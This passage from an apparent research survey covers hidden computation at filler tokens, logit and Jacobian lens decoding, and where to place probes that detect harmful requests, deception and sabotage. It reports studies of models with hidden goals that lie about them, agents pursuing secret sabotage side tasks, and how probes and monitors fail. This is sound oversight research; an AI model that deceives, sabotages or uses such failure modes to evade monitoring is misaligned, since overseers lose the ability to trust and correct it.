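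The masking result may not apply to other models. Qwen3-235B gains only a few points on multiplication, and outside researchers can't change the attention mask in Claude. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, Brauer and colleagues decoded intermediate results at the filler tokens and changed answers by swapping the tokens' contents, which suggests that these models use the filler to work on the question.

Filler can also change the form of the reply. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own servers, it got 90.6% of the multiplications right with ten examples, but close to 0% after a list of animals, fruits or colours. It had produced long outputs instead of short answers. A filler that makes a model follow the required format more often could also raise its score in a misleading way, so evaluators should report how many replies break the format in each condition.

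### Small models

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, report that the smallest models gain the most, which seems to contradict Greenblatt. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, and gave no worked examples. They took the option letter the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the model didn't have to write anything. The table shows accuracy with 256 spaces before the final "Answer:".

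| Model | MMLU, no filler | MMLU, filler | ARC, no filler | ARC, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 40.6% | 43.7% | 42.7% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0% | 57.8% | 74.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 67.1% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.7% | 77.6% | 92.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5% | 82.6% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The largest gain, 12.4 points for SmolLM2, was the best result across six kinds of filler and several lengths. Beyond about 1,000 tokens, accuracy in most cases eventually fell to roughly the level of guessing.

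Jang and colleagues conclude that filler gives small models extra computing capacity. Their attention maps show filler tokens attending to the question and the options, but this is weak evidence that the model uses the filler to work out its answer. Another possible explanation is that a small model given no examples may favour certain answer letters regardless of the question, and a run of spaces could weaken that bias. They didn't place the filler before the question or prevent it from attending to the question, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations. The second-smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, mostly got worse with filler, which doesn't fit a simple rule that smaller models benefit more.

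They tested versions of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, saved at different points in its training, with 64 line breaks as filler. The filler lowered ARC accuracy for most of pretraining and raised it slightly only near the end. During the later instruction training, the filler raised accuracy by about one point at every stage. Models can therefore develop some ability to benefit from filler, or at least to tolerate it, without being trained for it.

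### GPT-6 Astra

The most recent results come from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), which tested OpenAI's model in September 2026. The model used no hidden reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 replies. The table shows the change in accuracy when the prompt included a count up to a given number, in percentage points and corrected for guessing.

| Test | No filler | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
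|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Hashing | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Scheming questions with numerical answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

The gain in mathematics is about twice what Greenblatt found for Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 10.0 to 14.6 points at 500. The losses on the scheming questions are probably an effect of the prompt. Counting to 10 caused the largest losses, even though it adds very little text and can't reduce the model's computing capacity. These runs also added a sentence about filler to the system prompt, and nobody has tested that sentence separately for this model.

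GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, meaning it passes vectors through some of its layers more than once. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) finds that the model can often answer four- or five-step questions immediately, without filler. Looping adds depth at every position with or without filler, so the improvement from filler in mathematics still has to come from extra width or from an effect on the prompt.

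Uplift can't detect hidden computation that the model already completes without filler. In another of the September tests, Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups with perfect accuracy and no written reasoning, so filler couldn't improve its score.

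## Reading the computation at filler positions

An uplift shows that filler tokens improve a model's answers, but not what the model computes at them. Brauer and colleagues looked for this computation inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One question was "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The model has to retrieve 74 and 6 and add them to get 80. The prompt includes an instruction to reply with only a number, so neither 74 nor 6 should appear in the text. Finding them at the filler tokens would show an auditor a step that is missing from the text.

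### Four tasks with known hidden steps

The prompt begins with five worked examples. In each example, and after the test question, a line with "Filler:" and a row of dots is followed by a line with "Answer:". The table shows the accuracy on each of the four tasks without filler and with the best filler.

| Task | Example | Hidden value | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | 54% → 72% | – |
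| Two facts | Tungsten plus carbon | 74 and 6 | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, India | Chandigarh | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 79 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 got slightly easier equations, so the last row is not a direct comparison of the two models. The equations also include variables irrelevant to the question, which stops the model from just using the most recent numbers.

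Counting and the alphabet worked about as well as dots as filler. On the one-fact task, scrambling either sequence lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

The model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues tested this with Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, after suppressing its usual reasoning. On the equations, 927 of 1,300 attempts followed the requested format. Among these, accuracy was 29% with no filler, 39% when the model wrote 25 dots and 46% when it counted to 25. Most of the discarded attempts skipped the dots and answered immediately, so excluding them may have skewed the comparison. The result is still plausible, because a fixed row of dots allows the same computation whether it comes from the prompt or the model.

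### From the question to the filler to the answer

Brauer and colleagues first measured attention in DeepSeek V3 on one-fact questions. The position that produces the answer gives 70% to 90% of its attention to the instructions and worked examples, with or without filler. Adding filler shifts much of the rest from the question to the filler. At layer 40, the question's share falls from 15.8% to 3% to 4%, while ten dots receive 13% and 100 dots receive 18%. The filler positions give 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later filler positions also attend to earlier ones.

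This pattern would let information travel from the question to the filler dots and on to the answer. It doesn't show that information actually takes this route, because some heads might be using the dots as attention sinks.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read what the filler positions hold. For each layer and position, they checked whether the highest-ranked number in the lens output matched one of the three numbers in the problem. The table gives the layer and position where each match was most frequent, for the 244 two-fact questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots. The model has about 60 layers.

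| Value | In the tungsten question | Best position | Layer | Questions with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | 74 | The label "Filler:" | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | 6 | A dot | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 80 | Answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first atomic number is clearest at the label, before the dots, so the label seems to serve the same purpose as the filler. The two atomic numbers are clearest at nearly the same depth but different positions, and the sum appears several layers later. This fits the argument that filler adds width, since the model can retrieve two facts side by side but must have both before it can add them.

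The match for the sum is less informative, because a model that is about to write "80" must represent 80 near the top of the network. Without filler, the sum is also easy to decode at the answer position, while the two atomic numbers give a weaker signal and don't appear at separate positions.

### Transplanting the filler

To test whether the answer depends on these contents, Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching that they call a KV-cache transplant. In one example, the target question is "silicon plus 62" (answer 76) and the donor question is "tungsten plus 62" (answer 136). The model processes both prompts, and the researchers then replace the target's cached keys and values with the donor's at the filler tokens only. The model then answers the target prompt, which still contains the word "silicon".

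The experiment used 500 pairs of one-fact questions and 100 dots. The donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the tokens the model might write next. The model's vocabulary has about 129,000 entries, so rank 96 was already high, presumably because the model was already predicting a number. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases, and in 22% of cases where it had answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly.

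The equations gave a similar result. The transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed 35% of the answers, but only 6% became the donor's answer, so when it changed an answer, it usually disrupted the original calculation without replacing it with the donor's. One likely reason is that the answer position can still attend directly to the original question, which conflicts with the transplanted filler.

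In a more precise test, Brauer and colleagues checked whether the positions where the lens detects a number are the ones that matter. They paired two-fact questions that shared their second element, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon. They used 50 dots, which gave 53 filler positions including the label. At 12 of these, the lens detected the first atomic number in at least 15% of questions.

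| Positions transplanted | Rise in the donor answer's rank | Answers that became the donor's |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the lens finds the first number | 65 places | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |

The second atomic number gave the same pattern, with 16 positions accounting for 49 of the 58 places gained. Transplanting the dots favoured the donor's answer, which would not happen if they were empty sinks. If the lens were picking up irrelevant traces, the 12 positions would not have mattered more than the others, as they did.

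The transplants don't show whether the filler passed on tungsten's 74 or the finished sum of 136. The donor and target share the number 62, so either would make the donor's answer more likely. A donor with a different second number would separate the two cases. If the donor were "tungsten plus 20", an answer of 136 would mean that the model had taken 74 from the filler and added the target's 62, while 94 would mean that it had taken the finished sum.

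Like other patches, a transplant can't show that the filler adds computing capacity. The evidence for that is the uplift and the lack of any gain when the filler came before the question. This argument may not apply to other models, since *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* found a small gain in Qwen3-235B that remained when the filler couldn't attend to the question.

### How the layout differs from written reasoning

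The equations have a longer chain of steps (50, 100, 79, 158, 129 in the example above), which allows a comparison with written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues ran the lens on 500 problems in each of three conditions.

Without filler, DeepSeek V3 works through the chain in a single pass at the answer position, with the early values appearing in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots as filler, the values still appear in that order from lower to higher layers, but they are spread across the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it.

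So the computation at the dots looks like the model's ordinary single pass spread over more positions, rather than a hidden version of the written steps, in which 100 would appear at one dot and 79 at the next. This is what we would expect from the limit on depth. The comparison rests on heatmaps from one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the two algorithms differ.

A change in architecture can remove the limit. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds a state that a pretrained model carries from each token to the next, which makes every filler token another serial step. After training with filler, this model did 10 percentage points better with filler than without, while a standard model with the same training did worse. Up to 16 filler tokens didn't help, and most of the improvement came between 64 and 1,024. Setting the carried state to zero at the filler positions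 removed the gain. In such a model, the intermediate values might well appear one after another across the filler tokens, and an auditor would have to read the carried state too.

### Decoding without knowing the answer

The heatmaps require someone who already knows to look for 74 and 6. An auditor usually doesn't, so Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that starts only from the model's activations. For the tungsten question, it would work like this:

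1. Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and filler position. Each vector has 7,168 numbers.

2. Apply the logit lens to each vector in the upper half of the network, which gives every vocabulary token a probability. Then subtract the token's average probability at the same layer and position over all the questions. If $P_q(w \mid c)$ is the probability of token $w$ in cell $c$ for question $q$, and there are $N$ questions, the score is

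$$r_q(w, c) = P_q(w \mid c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q'=1}^{N} P_{q'}(w \mid c)$$

Suppose that in one cell "74" has a probability of 0.30 for the tungsten question and an average of 0.02 across all the prompts, while "filler" has 0.40 and 0.39. Subtracting the averages gives "74" a score of 0.28 and "filler" a score of 0.01, so a word that is common to all the prompts scores near zero.

3. Add up each token's scores over all the cells and keep the 50 highest. A token that appears weakly in many places can therefore rank as high as one that appears strongly in a few.

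4. Give the list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the reply. It returns its best guess and up to ten alternatives.

Brauer and colleagues print only one list, which seems to come from a question about boron and neptunium, whose atomic numbers are 5 and 93. The Chinese word for boron comes first with a score of 37.3, followed by "Neptune" (13.5), "filler" (9.0), "93" (8.7), a Chinese token meaning "number five" (7.0) and "5" (6.1). Neptunium's symbol, "Np", is seventh. Both models often represent concepts in Chinese, so an auditor who searched only for English words would miss some concepts.

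The procedure needs no training or labelled answers, but it needs some prior knowledge. The average in step 2 requires a batch of prompts with the same layout, which an auditor examining a single odd conversation wouldn't have. The judge's standard prompt for the two-fact task also includes the information that the model was doing a calculation and an instruction to give two numbers. On the harder questions about capitals, telling the judge to look for a city raised its accuracy by up to 13 points.

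When the filler was ten dots, subtracting the average helped the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, name both numbers in 82% of two-fact questions, up from 74%. But when the filler was counting, the subtraction lowered the accuracy of a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The average then included numbers, so subtracting it suppressed some that the model was using.

### How much the judge contributes

The table shows how often the procedure recovered the hidden values when the model had answered correctly. Without a judge, a value counts as recovered if it is among the top two numbers or words on the list. With a judge, it has to be among the judge's top two guesses. For two-fact questions, the procedure has to recover both numbers.

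| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

When Brauer and colleagues gave the judge the list from a different question, it found the right values only about 1% of the time, so it isn't simply guessing from its instructions. But with the matching list, it could either pick out 74 and 6 from the numbers or work them out from the words "tungsten" and "carbon", since they are those elements' atomic numbers. The element names are in the original question, so finding them at the filler tokens reveals little.

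Brauer and colleagues ran two more controls on the two-fact task that address this. One removed everything except the numbers from the list, and the other kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones.

| What Sonnet received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82% | 90% |
| Numbers only | 36% | 73% |
| Words, with the two correct numbers replaced | 39% | 28% |

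With only numbers, the judge did about as well as taking the top two, so its whole advantage comes from the context words. Its accuracy drops sharply when the correct numbers are missing, which largely supports Brauer and colleagues' conclusion that it chooses among numbers on the list rather than generating its own. But it still named both correct numbers in 39% of the DeepSeek V3 cases, and it must have inferred them from the element names or other clues. Some of the 82% therefore reflects the judge's knowledge of chemistry.

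For this reason, the letter and equation tasks are better evidence. A question about the third letter of element 14 doesn't contain the word "silicon", so the model must have retrieved it. In the equations, the variable names are nonsense and the judge has no context to use, yet the middle value is among the top two numbers 82% of the time. The next table shows how often each step of the chain in the earlier example was among the top five numbers.

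| Step | Value in the example | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Given in the prompt | 50 | 22% |
| Doubled | 100 | 42% |
| Value of the queried variable | 79 | 95% |
| Doubled again | 158 | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 65% |

At the filler positions, the number given in the prompt is harder to find than the values the model has to compute. If these positions only copied the prompt, the given number would be the easiest to find.

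When the procedure misses its target, it usually finds another part of the same calculation. In the equations, the top number was the queried variable's value in 55% of cases. Of the remaining cases, it was the next value in the chain in 67% and a number unrelated to the problem in 5%.

### What wrong answers reveal

The same method can show where a calculation went wrong. If DeepSeek V3 gives the wrong answer to the tungsten question, it may have failed to retrieve 74 or 6, or it may have retrieved both and failed to add them. The table compares right and wrong answers on the two-fact task with ten dots and no judge.

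| Among the top two numbers | DeepSeek V3, right | DeepSeek V3, wrong | Kimi K2, right | Kimi K2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both atomic numbers | 34% | 55% | 72% | 82% |
| The correct sum | 22% | 2% | 11% | 1% |

The atomic numbers are easier to find when the answer is wrong, because the sum no longer displaces them from the top two places. So errors on this task usually occur in the addition. The absence of 80 doesn't show whether the model formed no sum or a wrong one. An auditor could check this by searching for the number the model wrote.

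The models fail differently on questions about capitals. The correct city was among the top two words for about 58% of right answers in both models, but for 48% of wrong answers in DeepSeek V3 and 42% in Kimi K2. For some of the wrong answers, the model probably never retrieved the city.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents a concept in the same way as the last layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in an output changes when one slightly changes each number in an input. Here the input is the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The lens uses the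 average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model uses at its output to turn a vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

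Suppose vectors have two numbers. A middle layer stores "France" in the first number, as (5, 0), but the output step reads it from the second, so the logit lens gives "France" a score of 0. If the later layers normally move the first number into the second place, $J_\ell$ includes that move and turns the vector into (0, 5), which gives "France" a score of 5. Because $J_\ell$ is an average that includes later positions, the lens that uses it shows words the model is likely to use later as well as candidates for the next token.

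Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last token, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens ranking in successively higher layers. They also tested whether models use such intermediate concepts. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the replacement produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

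Ordinary words can also serve as filler. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively higher layers, and finally the rest of the word. Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. An auditor who examined only dots and template tokens would miss this calculation.

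The Jacobian lens adds little on the two-fact task. Brauer and colleagues fitted one to DeepSeek V3 and found each of the three numbers most clearly in the same layer and position as with the logit lens, with match rates within 2 points. This is unsurprising because the numbers are clearest in the upper layers, where the two lenses tend to agree. The main advantage of the Jacobian lens is in earlier layers, though its range is also limited. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the lens is most informative at roughly 38% to 92% of Sonnet 4.5's depth.

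### What these methods cannot read

Both lenses describe activations in terms of single vocabulary tokens. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose hidden steps are a number, an element or a city, so there was always a token to find. A goal or an intention to deceive has no single token, although a judge might infer it from related words. Their lens also can't detect computation the model does through attention patterns, or in directions that don't correspond to vocabulary tokens.

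Gurnee and colleagues give an example of a model using information that their lens doesn't show. They asked a Claude model to continue passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of the width. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When they asked the model for the width of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The absence of a number in the lens is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using one.

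Numbers can be difficult to study with the lens even when the model is reasoning with them. In another set of replacement experiments, Gurnee and colleagues could reliably swap one country for another, but swapping number words worked poorly. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

The decoding procedure also requires the full residual stream, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT. Brauer and colleagues mostly used compressed versions of the open models, but they got nearly the same results when they checked a higher-precision version of DeepSeek V3.

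None of the models studied had any reason to hide its work. The results don't show whether the procedure would succeed against a model that chose its filler strategically, or one whose training had made its hidden computation look like harmless token activity.

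## Choosing the token position for a probe

Reading filler tokens with a lens and a judge requires a batch of similar prompts and a second language model. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per vector, little enough computation that an auditor can run it on every conversation. The auditor must first choose which vectors to read. The table lists the usual choices, with position numbers from the Llama 3 prompt about France.

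| What the probe reads | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request (11) | It can draw on the whole request, before the template begins | The model may not have decided how to reply yet |
| End-of-turn token after the request (12) | It is the same in every prompt and easy to find, and in some models it holds a choice | What it holds differs between models |
| Last template token before the reply (16) | The model produces its first word from this vector | In late layers it mostly reflects that word |
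| Mean over the reply | Weak evidence can add up over many tokens | Irrelevant tokens dilute it and sinks distort it |
| Maximum over the reply | It can catch one revealing phrase in a long text | A single stray token can set it off |
| Learned attention pooling | Training finds the useful tokens | It has more parameters and can learn shortcuts |
| A follow-up question, added before reading | It draws scattered information to a known place | It costs extra computation, and its wording matters |

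In learned attention pooling, a trained vector scores every token, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the probe classifies the weighted average. A follow-up question is a new user message, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", that the auditor adds to a copy of the conversation.

### Matching the position to the target

A probe for harmful content should read a token where the model represents content, and a probe for intended behaviour should read one where the decision forms. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template. Their safety filter, Latent Guard, therefore takes the vector at the last token of the request and checks whether it groups with harmful requests that the model refused or with harmless ones that it accepted.

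On persuasion jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, the Latent Guard filter was right 75% of the time. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text, was right 17.8% of the time. The same method would probably have failed at the last template token. Jailbreaks tend to suppress the refusal signal there, so the vectors would look like those of accepted harmless requests.

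These prompts were all harmful, so the 75% is a detection rate and doesn't measure false alarms. Persuasion is also one of the jailbreak methods the filter detects best. Across jailbreak methods, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes the filter in its abstract as comparable to Llama Guard or better.

A probe has to be placed at exactly the right token. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens and found that hidden states grouped clearly by harmfulness only at the last token of the request. They also found that the harmfulness direction can vary between risk categories, so a filter trained on requests about weapons might miss requests about fraud.

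The last template token is a problem for truthfulness probes because it may reflect both the true answer and the answer the model is about to give. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge statements either honestly or wrongly on purpose. Under both instructions, probes at the last token before the reply predicted whether the model would answer "True" or "False", most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

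When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the intended answer are the same, so honest examples can't teach a probe to tell them apart. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth probes trained only on honest examples had an AUC near zero at the final layer, meaning they ranked almost every case backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive examples had an AUC of 1.000. So the auditor needs training data that includes deceptive examples, as well as a suitable position.

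If the probe reads the reply, the auditor also has to keep the label out of the tokens it reads. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a deception probe trained on factual statements that follow either an honest or a dishonest system prompt. The training text omits the last five tokens of each statement, so it breaks off at a point like "The blue whale is the", before the claim becomes true or false, and the probe has to rely on the model's intention.

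### Reading the same data at different tokens

The best evidence about positions comes from studies that change only the position. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a written choice favoured the short or the long term. The best probe was right about 93% of the time at the template's final line break and 99.2% of the time at the last token of the choice itself. These were probes for content, since the choice was already in the text.

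In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict how strongly Gemma 3 27B preferred a task, measured by its choices between pairs of tasks. Probes at three template tokens (the end-of-turn token, the role name and the last template token) were almost equally accurate, and all were visibly more accurate than a probe on the average activation over the task's tokens.

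Studies of pooling have no consistent winner:

- *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) looked for the step at which an agent's work went wrong. On one benchmark, averaging over each step's tokens found the right step 39% of the time, compared with 29% for the step's last token, which "mostly reflects what comes next".
- *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) classified sentences from company reporting. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.
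- In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averaging the last 5 or 10 tokens was often about as good as the last token on one dataset, and often worse on another.
- In *Monkey Jump* (2026), which classified texts by task, learned attention pooling was slightly ahead of the mean and maximum on most tasks. All three beat a single late token by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared probes that used the last token, the mean over tokens or learned attention. They tested them on deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. The best method depended on the behaviour and the data, so an auditor has to repeat the comparison for each new target.

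A probe trained at one position may not work at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied a direction from the last token to every token and took the highest score. In every case, this did worse than reading only the last token. The study didn't fit a direction to all the tokens, so the result doesn't show that taking the maximum is a bad choice in general.

Moving a probe a short distance can change how well it works. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compared 11 token positions. The probes worked best at the assistant header, as did the Jacobian lens (median AUC 0.72) and a language model trained to answer questions about activations (median AUC 0.63). On a reasoning benchmark, one probe's AUC fell from 0.93 at the header to 0.43 at the start of the reasoning that followed, while another's rose from 0.85 to 0.93 between the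 same positions.

### Four probe designs for sabotage and deception

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested four probe designs on nine models. They trained the probes to detect statements the model believes to be false, using up to about 153,000 conversations in which the text establishes the truth. They made about three quarters of the dataset by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or dishonest reply to existing conversations.

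All four designs read six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The table gives their sizes for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and their AUCs at detecting sabotage by agents running on that model.

| Design | Tokens it reads | How it reaches a score | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | One | A linear probe for each layer, averaged | 43,000 | 0.89 |
| MLPEnsemble | One | A small neural network for each layer, averaged | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
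| EFC | The last user and assistant messages | The average over tokens, and how values vary together across them | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | The last user and assistant messages | A small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

To monitor an agent, they added a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They made one copy of the conversation with the answer "No.", which is a lie if the agent has done something wrong, and another with the answer "Yes." They then subtracted the probe score for "Yes." from the score for "No."

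Suppose the probe gives 0.90 to "No." and 0.30 to "Yes." after an act of sabotage, a difference of 0.60. After a harmless action in a conversation about crime, it might give 0.75 and 0.70. Both of these scores are high because the conversation is about crime, but they differ by only 0.05.

With the question added, the last two messages are the question and its one-word answer, so even the larger designs don't read the tokens of the agent's actions directly. They can detect only information that attention has carried to the few tokens they do read.

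Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where some agents had instructions to do a hidden side task. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' visible actions. Steps before an agent began its side task counted as harmless, so a probe that only detected the hidden instruction would have raised many false alarms.

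The benefit of reading more tokens depended on the model. On most of the larger models, the four designs were within 0.05 of each other. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simplest design caught the most sabotage in SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-alarm rate. The wording of the question mattered most for small models, changing a probe's AUC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 but by at most 0.06 on the versions with 9 billion or more.

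The two single-token designs read the token just before the end-of-turn marker, which is normally the full stop after "No" or "Yes". They probably skip the marker because it closes the assistant's message and so, unlike the marker after a user's message, doesn't come just before a reply. The marker may still hold useful information, since Gilg and colleagues' preference probe separated true from false statements at end-of-turn tokens, including those after assistant messages.

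The same designs can detect some lies that the text doesn't reveal. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and compared these denials with true denials of goals the models didn't have. The axial probe had an AUC above 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. But its median of 0.908 was no better than the 0.913 from comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" after the follow-up question. Much of the probe's success may therefore come from that question.

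### How probes fail

Averaging activations over tokens lets one sink distort the result. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens. In one dimension of the residual stream, 99 tokens have values around 1, and the other, a line break that acts as a sink, has a massive activation of 1,000. The sink raises the average from about 1 to about 11.

If every reply had 100 tokens and one sink, this shift would be the same everywhere and do little harm. But in a reply of 50 tokens the shift is about 20, and in one of 200 tokens it is about 5, so the probe partly measures length. Averaging the probe's scores instead of the vectors doesn't help, because for a linear probe the two are identical:

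$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^\top h_i + b\right) = w^\top\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\right) + b$$

Taking the maximum in each dimension is worse because it keeps the 1,000 and discards every other value in that dimension. The auditor can exclude sinks or rescale each vector before averaging, as the EFC design does. If a vector has 4,096 numbers and a rescaled length of 64, the sink can add at most 64/100 = 0.64 to the average.

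Template tokens can also dilute an average. In Bajwa and Poesio's data on high-stakes situations, template tokens made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were the same in both classes. If their vectors also hardly differ between the classes, averaging over all tokens reduces the difference between the classes to about 47% of what it would be without the template tokens. Bajwa and Poesio therefore excluded them.

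A probe can fail when the chat template differs from the one used in training. Nemotron-3's template normally deletes the written reasoning from earlier turns, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes with the reasoning kept. The AUC of every probe design fell by 0.13–0.17 on the smallest Nemotron-3 model, to between 0.47 and 0.60, but changed by less than 0.02 on the largest. Only 5.5% of the training conversations contained any reasoning, which may explain the drop.

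Counting a fixed number of tokens back from the end is risky too, because the number of post-instruction tokens differs between models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses a safer method. It searches for the token ID of the marker that closes the user's message and uses the token just before it.

On the reasoning benchmark in the evaluation-awareness study, each prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the marker with an AUC of 0.973. A probe can easily pick up such a difference and score well without detecting whether the model recognised a test. A baseline that uses only the prompt's words would reveal this problem.

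What a probe detects can also change with the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe normally scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones, but it scored them higher when Gemma was prompted to be evil.

One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models had learned to steer customers towards a particular cloud provider, but only when the system prompt marked them as enterprise customers. The axial probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free customers, so an auditor who tested only the free setting would find almost nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free customers doesn't believe it has the goal.

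A probe with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate when the auditor limits false alarms. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and took the highest probe score over all the agent's tokens. The AUC for false claims was 0.979. The table shows how many of the 37 deceptive transcripts the probe caught at three thresholds.

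| False alarms per harmless turn | Deceptive transcripts caught | Harmless 16-turn transcripts with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (19%) | 15% |
| 2% | 21 (57%) | 28% |
| 5% | 37 (100%) | 56% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that false alarms on different turns are independent, so a 5% rate gives $1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$. False alarms probably cluster in certain transcripts, so the true figures would be lower. The probe also read GLM's activations instead of Gemini's, so it could detect only what GLM could work out from the transcript.

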